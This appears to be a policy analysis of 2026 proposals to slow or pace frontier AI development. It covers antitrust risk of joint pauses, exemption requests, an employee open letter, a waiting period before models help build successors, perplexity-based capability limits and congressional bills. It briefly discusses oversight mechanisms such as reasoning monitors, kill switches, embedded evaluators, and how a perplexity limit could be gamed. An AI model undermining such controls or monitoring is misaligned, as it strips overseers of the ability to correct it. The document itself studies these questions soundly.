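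American antitrust law treats these two subjects very differently. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits for competition against their harms. But courts condemn some kinds "per se", without considering the reasons for them. These include agreements to limit output, and a joint pause is an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

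Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to count safety as a benefit. In 1978 an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Court rejected this defense because Congress had already decided in favor of competition.

Felstead shows that the legal risk of a pause depends on its design. He considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then stop work on similar models. The risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to stop, because there is no agreement, and high if the companies sign a formal one. Each company could instead sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend than a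 formal agreement between the companies, but one company's failed test would still halt another company's work. The commitments, notices and penalties that make a pause effective are also a plaintiff's best evidence of an agreement.

Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* similarly states that companies face less legal risk if they invest in safety research together but set their own timetables. It adds that existing protections, such as the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, only partially cover a pacing agreement.

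Within a week of Amodei's September essay, four subscribers to AI services filed the first lawsuit, against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly endorsed the essay on the day it appeared, and that a slowdown would make paid subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). This argument is close to the Supreme Court's reasoning in the engineers' case.

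The suit looks weak, since the endorsements set no limit on anyone's work. But a defendant can spend years in court even if it wins, and one that loses pays triple damages. State attorneys general can also sue, whatever federal officials decide. Companies may therefore avoid forms of cooperation that a court would have allowed. The suit could also discourage the conditional pledges that campaigners want, because an exchange of such pledges between chief executives would look more like an agreement than anything the four leaders said in September.

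### Would an exemption help?

Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver to permit certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. In October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a much broader exemption that would let them slow development together.

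The main proposal in Congress, from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, would only let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill earlier in the year. Even if it becomes law, an exemption for sharing information would not protect an agreement to pause.

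Antitrust officials see little need for an antitrust exemption. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for one and compared them to digging a moat around the companies' business. The Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, Stanley Woodward, invited laboratories with specific concerns to a meeting, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. His department is considering new guidance, and a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity offers a model. In that statement, officials assured companies that they could usually share technical details of attacks and defenses, but the statement didn't cover the pace of development or the timing of releases.

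Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, and many would welcome guidance. One pointed out that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Guidance is easier to change than a statute, but it protects companies less. It describes only what the agencies intend to do, so private plaintiffs can still sue, although a court may find the agencies' reasoning persuasive.

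A law that required developers to pause would largely solve the legal problem because, as Felstead explains, companies that obey a legal mandate aren't conspiring. Industry bodies can spread filters, tests and warnings under existing law, but a joint pause probably has to come from a government.

### Laws that copy existing practice

Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic claims that lawmakers mostly require what companies already do. The laws in California, New York and the European Union support his claim, since they all build on safety frameworks that leading developers had already published. Anthropic's June proposal also builds on existing requirements. It would require a risk report at least every six months, as Anthropic's own policy does, and notice of serious incidents within 15 days, as California does.

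Lawmakers have good reasons to base a rule on a practice that a company already follows, since they can see that it is feasible and have wording to start from. The company that introduced the practice is also unlikely to oppose the rule, because it already bears the cost and would like its rivals to bear it too.

If Karnofsky is right, a safeguard can be worth adopting alone even when its direct benefit is less than its cost. In an earlier example, a misuse filter cost $30 million a year and brought $25 million in benefits if half the attackers switched to other developers, a net loss of $5 million. If all three developers had filters, the total benefit exceeded the total cost by $30 million. Suppose no law will require filters unless one company first shows that they work. The first filter is then worth its cost if it creates more than a one-in-seven chance of such a law (−5 × 6/7 + 30 ×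 1/7 = 0).

But lawmakers who copy a practice also copy its gaps, such as how easily a company can write a risk report that reveals little. Karnofsky's claim is also discouraging for the prospects of long pauses, because no company has tried one that lawmakers could copy.

### The July letter

The proposals of 2026 differ mainly in how they would be checked and enforced. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on July 28, employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (CNN, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, 2026). Senior executives also signed the letter (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). By August 2, 1,324 people had signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist,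 Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026).

The letter focuses on making a slowdown possible if the world ever needs one. Better verification tools would help meet the condition that compliance can be checked, and an international effort could eventually include laggards abroad. But the signatories didn't say when a slowdown should begin or who would enforce it, and they didn't commit their employers to anything. OpenAI endorsed the aim in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, saying that AI development might someday accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it.

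### Amodei's principles and the waiting period

In November, Amodei outlined legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, that the government could block unsafe models, and that developers would have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable.

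The speed limit would be a waiting period, possibly of 60 to 90 days, before a powerful new model could help build its successor. A qualified agency could extend the period, according to Freedom Bunker. Amodei compares the speed limit to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because the delay would give people time to study each model before the next round of automated research.

Anthropic itself waits 14 days, which is between 16 and 23 percent of the wait it recommends for everyone. The gap is a rare numerical measure of the difference between what a company will do alone and what it thinks everyone should do. Adopting the rest of the wait depends on a law, because a company with a lead of a few months could lose most of it by waiting 90 days alone with a single model.

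A legally required waiting period would satisfy more of the conditions than the other proposals. It is a single number, only a few companies would have to obey it, and embedded evaluators could check that they did. The law would also remove the antitrust problem for American developers. However, it would not cover developers abroad, and companies could dispute what counts as helping to build a successor.

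### OpenAI's limits on capability

Pachocki proposed on November 22 that developers agree not to cross certain limits until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone was a successor to the tools that monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric*. He considered this urgent because AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027.

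Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, turned this into two principles. Limits on how far AI may surpass people should evolve as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer should have to show that it has sufficient safeguards before it passes each limit. For the first limit, they would focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

Their preferred metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so lower is better. Perplexity gives the industry a single number to negotiate over. OpenAI has published its own perplexity figures, even though they are commercially sensitive.

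Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can, for instance, make a model much better at finding software flaws without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A developer that had reached the perplexity limit could keep making its models more dangerous without crossing it. A developer could also improve or worsen its score by choosing which text to test on.

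Altman and Brockman want to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, which partly answers Kaplan. But perplexity was attractive because it was a single number, and each added test gives companies something else to dispute. OpenAI also hasn't named anyone to verify the figures or punish a company that exceeds the limit. If the companies set the limits themselves, that would be the kind of agreement on output that worries antitrust lawyers.

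### The bills before Congress

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, is the most developed of the bills. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), a new under secretary of commerce could license independent organizations to assess companies' practices. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", and companies that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties.

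The original bill would have stopped states from adding substantive obligations on transparency, audits and incident reports. In November, Trahan published an outline that would preserve state laws with stronger protections, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that leading senators from both parties were discussing a different approach in September. Under it, the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test their products. "Reasonable" had no settled definition. If courts judged reasonableness by what other developers do, a careless industry would set a low standard, which is also the weakness of a lowering clause.

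The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut down their advanced systems. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligent AI. No company has offered to give up superintelligent AI permanently, so this bill is the clearest exception to Karnofsky's claim.

| Proposal | How anyone would check | Which laggards it covers | Penalty for breaking it | Antitrust problem |
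|---|---|---|---|---|
| July letter | With tools that don't exist yet | Potentially all, through an international effort | None | Small if governments run the effort |
| Amodei's principles | Embedded evaluators and audits | American developers of powerful models | The government could block a model | None for rules set by law |
| OpenAI's limits | Published perplexity and other tests | Any developer that agrees | None named | Serious, unless a government sets the limits |
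| FRONTIER Act | Licensed independent assessors | Developers above 10²⁶ operations | Suspension, civil or criminal penalties | None for rules set by law |

None of the bills has become law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. But President Trump suggested in September that he wouldn't sign new rules for AI. If every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto.

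### Regulatory capture

Many critics suspect that the leading companies want rules that will protect them from competition. Brivael Le Pogam, the start-up founder who compared Amodei's plan to Skynet, argues that companies with large legal teams would write the rules and shut out everyone else. He adds that Amodei talks at length about keeping AI under control but says nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. Lawmakers and smaller technology companies have similar worries about an antitrust waiver, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

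The charge is most convincing against a broad waiver, which would let the largest companies agree on how fast to compete. It is weaker against the FRONTIER Act, because a start-up that trains smaller models would be exempt. Anthropic's proposed threshold is lower, at 10²⁵ operations, but it applies only to companies that also have more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Even so, a growing company would start paying for audits and reports at about the time it became a serious rival. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by scaling the requirements to a company's size, as the FRONTIER Act does for audits. They could also get more help writing the rules from people who don't work for the leading companies.

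### China and open-weight models

A slowdown that binds only American companies could let Chinese developers catch up. Amodei puts the American lead at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. In Gould and Bostock's estimate, described earlier, a 60-day waiting period would delay superintelligence by 126 days, or about four months. If Chinese developers didn't slow down at all, that delay would use up between a third and two-thirds of the lead. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because Chinese developers learn from American models.

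Amodei would protect the American lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips and stopping Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. But the restrictions that make a slowdown safer for the United States also make it harder to persuade China to join. *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that China Daily described the proposed arrangement as a club that has drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list. The Global Times, another state newspaper, called it an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude the country from global governance.

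Narrower cooperation is still possible despite this hostility, and the two governments have already agreed on a hotline for reporting incidents. But Anthropic's conditional offer to pause may depend on developers in more than one country, and China is the hardest of those countries to bring into an agreement and to inspect.

Open-weight models create a similar problem inside any group of countries. The best ones were about four months behind the best closed models in early 2026. If their developers kept up that pace and weren't bound by a limit on capability, anyone could download a model above the limit about four months after the leading developers reached it and stopped. An agency can't recall such a model or impose a waiting period on everyone who has a copy, so a binding limit would have to stop developers from releasing the weights of any model above it, although Anthropic says it has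 never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

### Proposals that may be too weak

Other critics think Amodei's plan would slow AI far too little. Casar responded by repeating his call to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, and safety experts told Common Dreams that the plan wouldn't stop the most dangerous advances. Gould and Bostock also estimate that the plan would fall well short of the extra year or two Amodei hopes for.

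The FRONTIER Act's emergency power has a different weakness. The secretary can act only against an imminent catastrophic risk, but models can remain for a long time in what Anthropic called the "zone of ambiguity". A developer in that zone could continue until the evidence became clear, which might be after the harm had occurred.

A permanent ban avoids both problems but requires much more of every developer. It would need reliable inspection in the United States and abroad, and the companies closest to superintelligence would have the most to gain by cheating. A waiting period has a better chance of meeting the six conditions because it requires less of them, and lawmakers could lengthen it once evaluators had shown that they could enforce a short one.
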